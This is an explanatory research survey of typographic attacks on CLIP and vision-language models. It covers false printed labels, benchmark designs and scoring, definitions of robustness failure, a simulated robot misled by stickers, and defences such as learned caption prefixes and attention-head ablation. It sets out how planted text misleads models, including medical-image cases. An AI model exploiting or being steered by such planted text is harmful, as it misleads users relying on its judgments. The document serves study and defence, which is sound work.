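The reading questions needed different distractors, because a wrong object name is unlikely to compete with, say, the time on a clock. Waseda and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 write a phrase of one to three words that would suit the question but contradict the right answer, such as "Go" where the sign says "Stop". A program located the text that holds the answer, laid a grid of seven by seven cells over the photograph, and measured how far a box of text in each cell would be from it:

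$$d=\frac{\text{shortest distance between corners of the two boxes}}{\text{length of the picture's diagonal}}$$

The researchers sorted the cells by d into three equal groups and discarded the nearest, because a phrase there could leave even a person unsure which text the question meant. The middle group gives the hard version of the test, and the farthest group gives the easy version.

### Scoring the answers

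Multiple-choice questions need only ordinary accuracy, and guessing would score 25%. For open-ended object questions, Waseda and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to compare the model's answer with the names of all the Open Images classes and took the five closest. The score for a picture is

$$\mathbf{1}[T_5\cap Y\neq\varnothing]-\mathbf{1}[a\in T_5]$$

- T₅ is the set of five class names closest to the model's answer.
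- Y is the set of objects that are really in the picture.
- a is the false word.
- **1**[ ] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't.

An answer close to a real object but not to the false word scores 1, and the reverse scores −1. An answer that names both or neither scores 0. "An apple and a note reading iPod" would therefore probably score 0, although it is the best description of the picture.

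The measure also penalises some answers that the false word didn't influence. When the false word names something similar to the real object, it may be among the five closest classes to a correct answer. This would help explain why Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, after fine-tuning on RIO-Bench, got more than 99% of the hardest multiple-choice questions right but scored only about 44 on their open-ended versions. The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret.

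For reading questions, the score depends on agreement with ten people:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\min\left(1,\frac{n_i}{3}\right)$$

Here nᵢ is the number of people, leaving out person i, who gave the same answer as the model. The model scores 0.3 if one of the ten people gave its answer, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did, and 1 if four or more did. This scoring allows for questions on which people disagree about what the text says or how much of it to report.

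### What the untrained models scored

These results are for models that Waseda and colleagues had not fine-tuned. The false-text columns average over difficulty levels, except for the one that covers only the hard object words.

| Model | Object, no added text | Object, false word | Object, hard false word | Reading, no added text | Reading, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5% | 73.7% | 71.5% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
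| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5% | 68.3% | 66.2% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 96.9% | 65.9% | 58.0% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3-VL-8B | 96.1% | 72.4% | 66.2% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 95.5% | 59.2% | 53.3% | 65.5% | 56.2% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1% | 51.3% | 44.9% | 72.3% | 66.3% |

Every model named the object almost every time when no word was added, but accuracy fell by between 20 and 41 points when one was. With 3,166 pictures, chance can account for only a point or two of this drop. An inability to recognise the objects can't explain it either, since the models recognised them when no word was added.

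Of the six models, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores highest on object questions about images with false labels and lowest on reading. A test with only those questions would have ranked the worst reader first. But poor reading doesn't fully explain which models resist false words, because Qwen-3-VL-8B comes a close second on the object questions and reads far better.

False words lowered accuracy more when they named something similar to the real object. Qwen-2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 71.5% with distant words, 68.2% with medium ones and 58.0% with close ones. As with vodka and water, a false word has more influence when the object's appearance does less to rule it out.

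The reading scores fell by only 4 to 9 points, but this does not show that the models handle reading questions better. The distractors are phrases of a different kind, the researchers kept them away from the relevant text, and the questions often indicate which text is relevant. A model must also choose between two texts here, which is a different skill from choosing between a text and an object.

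### Limits of RIO-Bench

Using CLIP to pick the right answer is awkward in a test about text, because writing in an image affects CLIP's choice and all of these photographs contain text. Suppose annotators had marked a photograph with both "bottle" and "beer", and the word "beer" was legible on the bottle. CLIP would probably rank "beer" higher, making it the right answer. That answer would still be true, since CLIP chose only among objects in the picture. But the test may contain more objects with their names on them than a random choice would give, which would help models that read when no text has been added. Some of the fall in accuracy would then come from the added false word conflicting with a true word already on the object. Checking the chosen answers by hand on a few hundred pictures would show how common this is.

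The added words also float in the picture, more like captions or watermarks than labels. Nothing ties them to the object in the question, so the model doesn't have to consider who attached them or whether they describe the object. Floating words are easy to produce and control, but the scores may not carry over to price tags or misprinted packaging. The photographs of tagged objects that Wang and colleagues used are closer to those cases.

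Unlike the full design, this test also uses different attacked pictures for the object and reading questions. The pictures show the same scene but contain different false text, so the sum of the two scores can't show whether a model changed its answer to suit the question.

The most serious gap is that no condition adds a true label. Some photographs already have one, but the scores don't separate them from the rest. In the attacked multiple-choice questions, the added word is always one of the wrong options, so a model that learned to avoid printed answers would score better on those questions. The scores also don't show how much a model loses by ignoring text that would have helped it.

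### What happens when the label is true

Fort's *Pixels still beat text* (2021) tested that missing condition on CLIP in the experiment described earlier. Fort wrote the class names on paper by hand and pasted an image of the correct name onto each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. For example, CLIP had classified one picture of a frog as a bird until Fort added the label "frog".

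The benefit is 12.6 points, the maximum possible. A model made insensitive to text would have gained none of this. CIFAR-10 favours reading because its pictures are so small that many are hard to make out. A label adds little to a clear photograph of an apple.

A model that copied every sticker would score 100% with true stickers, so CLIP's perfect accuracy doesn't show that it used the text appropriately. Fort gave examples in which a false sticker changed the answer, such as a bird classified as a deer, but didn't report how often this happened across the whole test set. His result should be paired with a false-label result, for the same reason that SCAM's should be paired with a true-label one.

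For newer models, the nearest equivalent comes from Lu and colleagues, who replaced the misleading text in 1,810 pictures with other text. Some replacements offered an answer to the question the model was asked. Two vision-language models were 10 to 12 points more accurate when that answer suited the picture than when it didn't. When the text was unrelated to the question, whether it suited the picture made little difference. So a note reading "Tuesday" on an apple would be a poor distractor in a test that asks about fruit, and a model's success with it would prove little.

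In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) included all three text conditions in VisualTextTrap, a test of 6,057 video questions. They added matching text to check that models use it rather than reject all overlaid text. They also graded each false text from 1 to 5 by how directly it contradicts the video, so the results can show whether a model is misled by weak contradictions or only by strong ones. The questions are about objects, actions, timing and position, so VisualTextTrap doesn't test whether models read the text when asked to.

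### Seeing an egg and reading "egg"

A model can also make the opposite error and report the object when the user wanted the text. Wang and colleagues showed CLIP a picture of eggs with the word "eraser" and offered captions such as "text of eraser" and "text of egg". CLIP assigned a probability of 97.6% to "text of egg", although the word "egg" did not appear in the picture.

Such errors were common. Over six sets of pictures with added words, CLIP picked the right word 39.3% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 61.6% for flowers and 30.7% for ImageNet pictures, where there are many more words to choose from.

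CLIP's tendency to treat captions as bags of words would explain both why it calls an apple an iPod and why it reads "eraser" as "egg", so it would be odd to say that it reads too much in the first case and too little in the second. If it treats captions this way, the words "text of" do little to stop "egg" from matching the eggs in the picture. Under either kind of caption, the stronger of the object and the lettering in the picture's vector tends to determine the answer. A repair that weakens the lettering would therefore correct the apple error but make the egg error worse.

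### Which models the evidence covers

SCAM, the handwritten-note test by Westerhoff and colleagues, matches its original photographs with copies that have the writing covered and copies that have the same words typed back in. Comparing the versions shows that the writing causes the errors. On average, 99 contrastive models lost 26 points to handwriting and 36 to typed words, so typed distractors like RIO-Bench's are a reasonable but harsher substitute. The study also found that vision-language models with larger language models are less susceptible and do better on separate tests of reading, so a model can resist false labels without losing its ability to read. The trend has exceptions, such as Gemma 3, which scored 58.1% with 4 billion parameters, 52.0% with 12 billion and 81.7% with 27 billion.

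RIO-Bench's published results cover six fairly small models, the newest of which is Qwen-3-VL-8B, from 2025. No one appears to have published scores on a crossed test for the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from tests that each cover only half of the design.

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested false labels on Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026. They used 52 close-up photographs, half of harmless moles and half of melanomas, and printed the wrong diagnosis in small letters in a corner. Accuracy fell from 58–62% to 0–2%, but the models' stated confidence hardly changed.

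That is far below the 96.8% that GPT-4o, an older model, scored on SCAM, but the tasks are very different. Guessing would score 50% on the skin photographs, so the models had little visual evidence to weigh against the word. A diagnosis printed on a clinical image would also usually come from someone who knew it. Because the models repeated the word almost every time, they would probably have scored close to 100% with true labels, but Güler and colleagues didn't test this. The result does show that a high score on household objects doesn't guarantee a high score on pictures the model finds difficult.

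*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent closed models on 300 pictures in which sharply outlined text lay over softly shaded text. People could read both. At full size, most of the models read the outlined text nearly as well as people did but almost never got all of the shaded text. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the models could read the shaded text but not the outlined text. A model may therefore resist a false label only because it can't read the lettering at that size, and only asking it to read the text in the same picture can reveal this.

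Anyone choosing a current model will have to run the crossed test on it, preferably with pictures from the intended use. Showing 100 scenes with a blank, a false and a true label, and asking both questions each time, gives 600 answers per prompt. Each of the six accuracies would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect losses as large as those in RIO-Bench but too large to separate two good models. Because the scenes are matched, it also helps to count how many answers change from right to wrong when the false label appears, and how many change from wrong to right. For GPT-5.4 on the skin photographs, the counts were 30 and 1.

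## Deciding whether a wrong answer is a robustness failure

Adding a false label to skin photographs changed 30 of GPT-5.4's answers from right to wrong. We can call those 30 answers robustness failures only if we know that they were wrong, that the label caused them, and that the right answer stayed the same when the label appeared. Comparing matched pictures with and without the label shows whether the label caused the change. The other two points depend on what question the model was asked, and definitions of typographic attacks often assume them.

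### What the definitions take for granted

The most exact definition comes from *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, by Bohan Liu, Wenqian Ye and colleagues. They count a model as vulnerable if

$$P\big(F(T(x,y_{\text{text}}))=y_{\text{text}}\big)\gg P\big(F(T(x,y_{\text{text}}))=y_{\text{img}}\big)$$

- x is a picture, and y_img is its true class.
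- T(x, y_text) is the same picture with the word y_text added.
- F is the model, and ≫ means "is much greater than".

In words, the model answers with the added word far more often than with the picture's class.

The formula treats y_img as the right answer both before and after someone adds the word. This works for a cat with "Goose" printed over it if the question is which animal the picture shows. But the formula doesn't account for the question being asked. If the question is what the text says, y_text is the right answer, and the formula still counts a model that reads it perfectly as vulnerable. For a bottle of clear liquid, nobody can tell what y_img is without reading the label.

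The definition is also stricter than the evidence supports. Liu and colleagues tested five unmodified versions of CLIP on four sets of pictures with false words, which makes 20 comparisons. The word was the more common answer in only two, by 53.3% to 46.1% and by 51.1% to 48.3%. The models still lost a lot of accuracy. One of them named the object in 56.6% of ImageNet pictures with added words, compared with 83 or 84% of ordinary pictures of the same classes. A definition based on that loss would fit the results better than one based on which answer is more common.

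In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use a much broader definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most research at the time concerned changes to pixels too small for people to notice, but this definition doesn't require a small change, or even an original picture. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by whether they may make only changes that nobody can see, make any change that preserves the content, or supply any input they like. A note on an apple is visible but preserves the content, since the fruit is still an apple. They found no convincing real case in which an attacker needed the change to be invisible, so the note's visibility is no reason to treat it as harmless.

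Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example by what the attacker intended. They mention pedestrians who wear shirts with road signs printed on them, which many shops sell. If a self-driving car brakes for such a shirt, the picture isn't an adversarial example, because nobody designed the shirt to fool the car. The mistake is just as dangerous as one caused by an attacker, and the term "robustness failure" covers both.

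*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which human judges decide the right answer. A model must classify each picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers may submit any picture, and at least three judges look at it. If any of them is unsure, the organisers reject it. A model loses if it confidently gives one answer when the judges unanimously give the other. Abstaining doesn't count as a mistake, but to enter, a model must answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures.

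If a bicycle had the word "bird" painted on its frame, the judges would have to say whether the photograph contained a bird or a depiction of one, such as a toy, a painting or a cartoon. The instructions don't mention words, but most people presumably wouldn't count a word as a depiction, so the picture would be valid and answering "bird" would be a mistake. The judges must also confirm that nothing covers any part of the object, so a note stuck over the frame might get the picture rejected, and OpenAI's apple would fail that rule too.

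| Definition | Inputs it covers | What sets the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Pictures with a false word added | The picture's class before the change |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Anything an attacker designs to cause a mistake | Left open |
| Brown and colleagues | Any picture | Unanimous judges answering a stated question |

Brown and colleagues' approach is the most useful for labelled objects because their judges see the finished picture, including the lettering, and know the question being asked.

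### Why "iPod" looks like a failure

Sticking a note on a Granny Smith apple doesn't change what the fruit is, so "Granny Smith" is still the right answer if the question is about the fruit. The note does change the picture, though, and some questions are about the picture. Words can also help make an object what it is, as when printing "Admit one" on a strip of card makes it a ticket, but few objects are like tickets.

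The note doesn't mislead people, which also counts against the model. If we can get the right answer from the same pixels, a model that can't is missing something. But the evidence that people aren't misled is limited. There seems to be no published measurement of how people answer "What is this?" when they see objects with false labels. İncidelen and colleagues showed ten people pictures with two layers of text. The participants read both layers correctly in 96% of the full-size pictures, but they were asked only for the text, not to name an object. Psychology experiments with words printed over pictures show that a wrong word slows people down, which isn't the same as changing their answer.

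The claim therefore depends on common sense, which is surely right about the apple but probably wrong about a bottle of water labelled "vodka". Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage and disguises fool people too. Human answers are also not always the right standard, since in medicine, for example, one may want a model that does better than people.

The security argument for counting these errors as robustness failures is that anyone can write a note. If a shop's checkout identifies fruit by whatever words are visible, customers can choose what they pay by attaching a false label. The best reply is that a person who can attach a note can usually do something simpler. Gilmer and colleagues discuss attacks that alter stop signs so that self-driving cars misread them, and observe that knocking a sign over takes less skill and works every time. This weakens the claim that typographic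 attacks are a special danger, but it doesn't address false labels that nobody planned, such as an old price sticker or the label on a reused jar.

### Why it may not be one

Defenders of the model can say that the word was good evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give this argument a precise form. A feature, for them, is any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

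$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\geq\rho>0$$

and it is robustly useful if it also satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma>0$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over pictures, Δ(x) is the set of changes an attacker may make to picture x, and "inf" means we take the most damaging of those changes. A useful feature tends to agree with the class, and a robustly useful feature still tends to agree with it after the most damaging change.

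The invented figures from the vodka example show how a word can pass one test and fail the other. Let y be +1 for vodka and −1 for water, and let f be +1 if the word "vodka" is visible and −1 if it isn't. The word is visible on 80% of vodka bottles and 1% of water bottles. The average of y·f is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for vodka and 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for water, or 0.79 overall if the two are equally common, so the word is a very useful feature. Suppose an attacker can write "vodka" on any bottle but can't remove the word. The figure for vodka stays at 0.6, but the figure for water falls to −1, and the overall average becomes −0.2, which means the word indicates the wrong class more often than the right one.

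Ilyas and colleagues showed that neural networks rely on features like this even when people can't see them. They changed each training picture very slightly until an existing classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong. A new classifier trained on these pictures still did well on ordinary test pictures, so the tiny changes must have carried real information about the classes.

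Later work disputes how widely this holds. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such noise-like patterns are useful, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that exploit fragile features from those that exploit blind spots in a particular network. Much of this dispute doesn't apply to written words, because people can see them and counts of words on objects show that some are highly predictive of what the object is.

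A feature's predictiveness explains why a model makes the mistake, but it doesn't make the answer correct. Ilyas and colleagues say that training to maximise accuracy gives a classifier no reason to prefer robust features to fragile ones, and that people judge the result by their own standard. Someone who asks which fruit is in a picture has set that standard, so a feature that helps on most pictures can still produce a wrong answer on that one.

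A related defence is that training rewarded the model for using text. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe many cases in which a model met its training objective in a way nobody wanted. They call a rule a shortcut if it works on test pictures like those used in training but fails on pictures that differ systematically. In their simplest example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

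Another of their cases resembles reading a label. A classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common among patients at some hospitals. The token was real evidence, and training had rewarded its use, but the doctors wanted to know about the patient's lungs.

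This suggests that reading a label is a shortcut whenever the user wanted the model to recognise the object by its appearance. But if the task is to say what business a building houses, the user wants the model to read the sign, and guessing "bakery" from a striped awning is the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Somebody has to state it, because the data can't identify it and a rule that training rewarded may not be the intended one.

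The remaining defence of a wrong answer is that the question was vague. This works well for OpenAI's demonstration, where the candidate captions did not specify the task, but not when the question is clear. In RIO-Bench, false words still misled models that were asked only which object was present.

### Best on average and still exploitable

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring error in two different ways. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for turning pictures into answers. Then

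$$\text{average error}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x)\neq y]\big]$$

$$\text{worst-case error}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\mathbf{1}[\pi(x+\delta)\neq y]\Big]$$

- x is a picture, and y is the right answer to the question about it.
- Δ(x) is the set of changes an attacker may make, including no change.
- **1**[ ] is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

Average error measures how often a classifier is wrong on unmodified pictures. Worst-case error measures how often at least one permitted change to a picture would result in a wrong answer. Both formulas use the same right answer y, so the set of permitted changes Δ(x) may include only changes that keep y correct.

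For the identical bottles, a classifier that trusts the label answers "vodka" if the word is visible and "water" if it isn't. For fruit, suppose that appearance alone gives the wrong variety 1% of the time, and that true stickers would correct half of those mistakes.

| Policy | Average error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Bottles: trust the label | 10.5% | 60% |
| Bottles: ignore the label and guess | 50% | 50% |
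| Fruit: let any label overrule the fruit | 0.5% | 100% |
| Fruit: ignore labels | 1% | 1% |

In both settings, trusting the label is better on average and worse under attack. How often an attacker has to be present before ignoring the label becomes the better choice differs enormously. If an attacker reaches a share a of the pictures, a policy's expected error is (1 − a) times its average error plus a times its worst-case error. Setting the expected errors of the two policies equal gives the break-even share

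$$a^{*}=\frac{e-A}{W-A}$$

where e is the error from ignoring the label, and A and W are the average and worst-case errors from trusting it. For the bottles, a* is 39.5/49.5, or about 80%. For fruit, it is 0.5/99.5, or about 0.5%. A reader of bottles should go on trusting labels unless attackers reach four bottles in five, while a fruit sorter that lets labels overrule the fruit is the worse choice if one apple in 200 carries a malicious note.

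Gilmer and colleagues include a comparison of this kind that one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had worked on. A model hardened against small pixel changes was a better choice than an ordinary model only if attackers using such changes were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume there is never an attacker and too pessimistic to assume there is always one. A real calculation would also weight each error by the harm it does, since giving vodka to someone who asked for water is worse than the reverse.

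Brown and colleagues want models that never make a confident mistake. With the identical bottles, a model can guarantee that only by abstaining every time, which makes it useless. Their contest avoids the problem because judges couldn't agree about such a picture, so the organisers would reject it. Demanding perfect worst-case behaviour makes sense only when the picture shows the answer in some way that the attacker can't change.

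### When ignoring the label is the error

Suppose a shelf holds identical bottles, some correctly labeled "vodka" and the rest correctly labeled "water". A model that ignores text will give every bottle the same answer and be wrong about one group or the other. A test with only false labels would not reveal this.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this kind of fault excessive invariance. They found that networks were too sensitive to changes that don't matter for the task and not sensitive enough to relevant ones. In almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture, they could replace the content that determined its class without changing the network's internal response. They attribute this partly to the standard training loss.

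| Fault | Right answer | Model's answer | Labelled example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too sensitive | Stays the same | Changes | An apple gets a note reading "iPod" |
| Too invariant | Changes | Stays the same | A bottle of vodka replaces a bottle of water, and both have true labels |

Fixing one fault can make the other worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more vulnerable than ordinary classifiers to changes that altered the true class. Such a classifier has learned to give the same answer to every picture near a training example, even if some show something else.

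That experiment concerned pixels, but the same trade-off can occur with text. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' mirroring experiment, CLIP became better at naming falsely labelled objects but lost almost all its ability to read.

A test for excessive invariance needs photographs of two real bottles whose contents are known. Editing "water" into "vodka" in a photograph doesn't change what is in the bottle, so it can't show that the model should have changed its answer.

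### Meaning or letter shapes

The defence that the model read the label correctly assumes that the model can read. It might instead recognise only the look of certain words, as a person who knows no Japanese might recognise the Japanese word for "toilet" on a sign.

In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) tested this with pairs of words. Some pairs, such as "sofa" and "couch", mean the same but look different, and a network that represents meaning should give them similar vectors. Others, such as "horse" and "house", look alike but differ in meaning, and a network that represents letter shapes should give those similar vectors. Wang and Ma tracked these representations layer by layer. They also measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its vectors vary.

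In the early layers, spelling and meaning competed. In later layers, the intrinsic dimension fell and the network got better at telling meanings apart, but mostly because it got better at telling spellings apart. Meaning became clearly distinct only in the final block. Wang and Ma conclude that the network treats words as visual textures for most of its depth.

This doesn't quite refute the defence. A zero-shot classifier uses the network's final output vector, which comes after the block in which meanings separate. Goh and colleagues' results also suggest that CLIP's output reflects more than spelling, since "meow" changed the classification of nearly half of the pictures to Siamese cat. But a network could have learned to link the shape of "meow" directly to captions about cats without being able to read in general. Near misses such as "senors" for "senior" also worked for Qraitem and colleagues,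 which is consistent with a system that relies heavily on shape.

One can test a particular model by replacing the word on the note with a synonym and then with a lookalike. If "music player" has nearly the same effect on the apple as "iPod", the model is using the word's meaning. If "tripod" does, the model is using the word's shape. The result affects how much a right answer should count in the model's favor and how well the model is likely to handle unfamiliar words. It doesn't determine whether an answer is right, since a model that recognizes only the shape of the word "taxi" will still identify taxis. A model that relies on shape will also confuse brands with similar names, even when every label is true.

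### Four verdicts and their tests

Once someone has written down the task, an answer that follows the text can get one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | The text led the model to the right answer | Compare the answer with the written specification |
| Underspecified task | The question has more than one reasonable interpretation | Ask several people what the question wants, then make it exact and try again |
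| Overweighted evidence | The text was fair evidence, but the model relied on it too much | On ordinary pictures where text and appearance disagree, compare how often the model follows the text with how often the text is right |
| Robustness failure | The text made a right answer wrong without changing what the right answer was | Compare matched pictures with the text present, covered and replaced by a meaningless string |

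The first step is to check the task specification, because it may settle the question. If the task is to transcribe the note, "iPod" is correct. Reading the note accurately isn't enough if the task asks for something else.

Judges like those of Brown and colleagues can show whether a task is underspecified. If some answer "an apple" and others "an apple with a joke on it", they may agree about everything in the picture and disagree only about how to interpret the question. The fault then lies with whoever set the task. It is still worth testing the model again with an exact question, because if it still answers "iPod" to "Which variety of fruit is this?", the vagueness of the original question no longer explains the error.

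Testing for overweighted evidence takes many pictures, because one picture can't show how reliable a kind of text is. Suppose text and appearance disagree on 200 photographs from a shop, and the text is right on 80 of them. A model that follows the text on 180 is relying on it too much. The photographs must come from ordinary use, because a collection of deliberately false labels would make any use of text look excessive. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias towards text that accompanies a picture rather than appearing in it. They call this "blind faith in text" and suspect that it comes from training on much more pure text than text with pictures. Using larger language models reduced the bias only slightly.

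Overweighted evidence and robustness failure can occur together or separately, because the first concerns how a model weighs evidence and the second concerns how a change affects its answer. When a fruit sorter calls the apple an iPod, it is both, because the note changed the answer and had far more influence than its likelihood ratio could justify. Molmo's mistake about the almond milk was only overweighted evidence, because "organics" belonged on the carton and nobody had changed anything.

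The mistakes on the skin photographs are robustness failures, even though the models may not have overweighted the text. The models could infer little from the skin itself, and a diagnosis written on a clinical picture is usually reliable, so a sensible reader might have made the same mistakes. But typing a word doesn't change the patient's condition, and a clinic would want to know that its system could make these mistakes.

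### A robot sent to fetch an object

A command to fetch something removes most of the vagueness, because it specifies which object the person wants. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied such commands in a simulated home, where a robot had to find a named object, carry it to a given place and put it down. The researchers added a printed sticker with the object's name to each scene and left the real object where it was.

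Iranmanesh and Liu started with 1,199 tasks. Without any sticker, the robot completed only 10 of them, and in another 49 it did everything except put the object down. In 860, it never found the object. They kept the 59 tasks in which the robot had shown it could fetch the right object, so that they could attribute any new mistake to the sticker.

| What the robot did without a sticker | Tasks | Wrong object picked up with a sticker |
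|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 10 | 7 (70.0%) |
| Failed only at putting the object down | 49 | 33 (67.3%) |
| Total | 59 | 40 (67.8%) |

In 37 of the 40 wrong picks, the robot took the sticker itself. In the other three, it took a knife that stood in front of a partly hidden sticker. In seven tasks, it then delivered the wrong object to its destination. In the 19 tasks where the sticker didn't cause a wrong pick, the robot behaved as it had before.

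The robot used CLIP to compare a cropped picture of each object it detected with the name of the wanted object, and accepted any match with a similarity of at least 0.28. In the scenes the researchers checked, the right objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so the rule worked well until a written name scored as high as the real object. The robot then stored the identity CLIP had given the object on a map and didn't check it again before grasping. Sometimes it detected the sticker, moved away for several seconds, then returned and picked up the labeled object.

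CLIP matched the word "cup" on a sticker with the command to fetch a cup. Calling this a correct reading is implausible because a sticker isn't a cup, and nobody who gives that command wants a sticker. The task isn't meaningfully underspecified either, since no reasonable interpretation of the command makes the sticker the right object.

That leaves robustness failure, and the 40 wrong picks meet the definition. The wanted object was still in the room, the command was the same, and the robot had picked up the right object when there was no sticker. The formula of Liu and colleagues doesn't fit the case well, because the sticker wasn't attached to an object with a class of its own. But the right answer to the whole task, which object to fetch, stayed the same. A run with blank stickers would have confirmed that the word caused the mistakes, and not just the presence of an extra item in the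 room.

The robot probably also gave the stickers too much weight, since a flat sticker looks nothing like a cup, but the study can't establish this. Every sticker was misleading, so the results don't show how the robot would do in a home where most labels are true. The robot made a slightly different error with the three knives, applying a word in the background to the object in front of it.

The 67.8% figure doesn't estimate how often household robots would make this mistake, because the researchers placed the stickers where the robot was likely to see them, and the 59 tasks are about 5% of the original set. The robot as released didn't use CLIP and wasn't vulnerable to written words. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on similar models, and report that they had also misled one such system, EmbCLIP, in navigation tasks.

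The objection from Gilmer and colleagues also applies, because a visitor who can leave a sticker in someone's home could just as easily hide the cup. Ordinary household text may be the more common problem. A robot with the same rule, asked for a cup, might bring a cardboard box correctly labeled "cups".

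## Choosing a repair that fits the task

The right repair depends on whether the system will ever need to read text. The robot that fetched a sticker reading "cup" would have done better with a model that couldn't read, but such a model would be worse for a blind person trying to identify a bottle. The choice also depends on what the deployer can change, since some repairs require access to the model's internals and others require only its inputs and outputs.

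### Where text is never wanted

A fruit sorter can do with text suppression, which makes a model less sensitive to all text in images. An early method left the picture alone and changed the captions. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, learned one artificial word to put before every class name, so that a caption reads "a photo of a", then the new word, then "dog". The new word is just a vector that the text encoder receives where it would otherwise receive an ordinary word's vector. Training adjusts that vector and leaves both of CLIP's encoders as they were. It uses pairs of pictures, one plain and one with a wrong class name printed on it, and minimises

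$$L=-\log p'(y\mid \bar{x})+3\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p'(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

- x is the plain picture, x̄ is the same picture with the wrong word, and y is the true class.
- p gives the probabilities with ordinary captions, and p′ gives them with the new word added.
- D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

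The first term rewards naming the object despite the printed word, and the second keeps the answers on ordinary pictures close to what they were. Accuracy rose from 46.82% to 64.52% on photographs of objects with wrong tags, and fell from 61.55% to 60.91% on ordinary pictures. An older method, which passes CLIP's vectors through a learned matrix, was almost as accurate on the tagged photographs but cut accuracy on ordinary pictures to 49.50%.

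This repair doesn't change the picture's vector, so leaving out the new prefix word restores the original model and its ability to read. A system could include the word for object questions and omit it for reading questions, as long as it can distinguish the two.

Later repairs mostly work inside the image encoder. The encoders they target cut a picture into patches and process them in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, small units that gather information from some patches more than from others. The heads add information to one extra vector, the class token, and CLIP compares the token's final value with the captions.

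Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the point at which printed words get into the class token. They trained linear probes on it after every layer, some to name the object and some to name the word. The object became gradually easier to identify from layer to layer. The word was hard to identify until about halfway through, then quickly became easy, and by the last layer the probes got it right more than 99% of the time. So they searched for the heads that bring the words in, and switched them off:

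1. Print text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs, and measure how much of each head's attention to the picture falls on the text.
2. Rank the heads by that share.
3. Go down the ranking, switching off one head at a time. Keep a head off only if this raises accuracy on pictures with false words.
4. Stop when the next head would bring the loss on ordinary pictures to one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have not helped.

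Switching off a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The search chose few heads, from 8 out of 144 in the smallest model to 29 out of 288 in the next. In the best result on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 46.70% to 68.76% on pictures with false words and fell by 0.66 points on the untouched pictures. The search had used training pictures from that same set, so the results on handwritten notes are better evidence. On three sets of pictures with such notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures sometimes fell by more than one point. For example, one model lost 1.74 points at naming types of aircraft.

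Hufe and colleagues also repaired a contrastive model made for skin lesions. On one set of photographs, a printed wrong diagnosis lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads raised it back to 81.4%. On a harder set with seven possible diagnoses, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 19.5%, and the repair raised it only to 24.4%.

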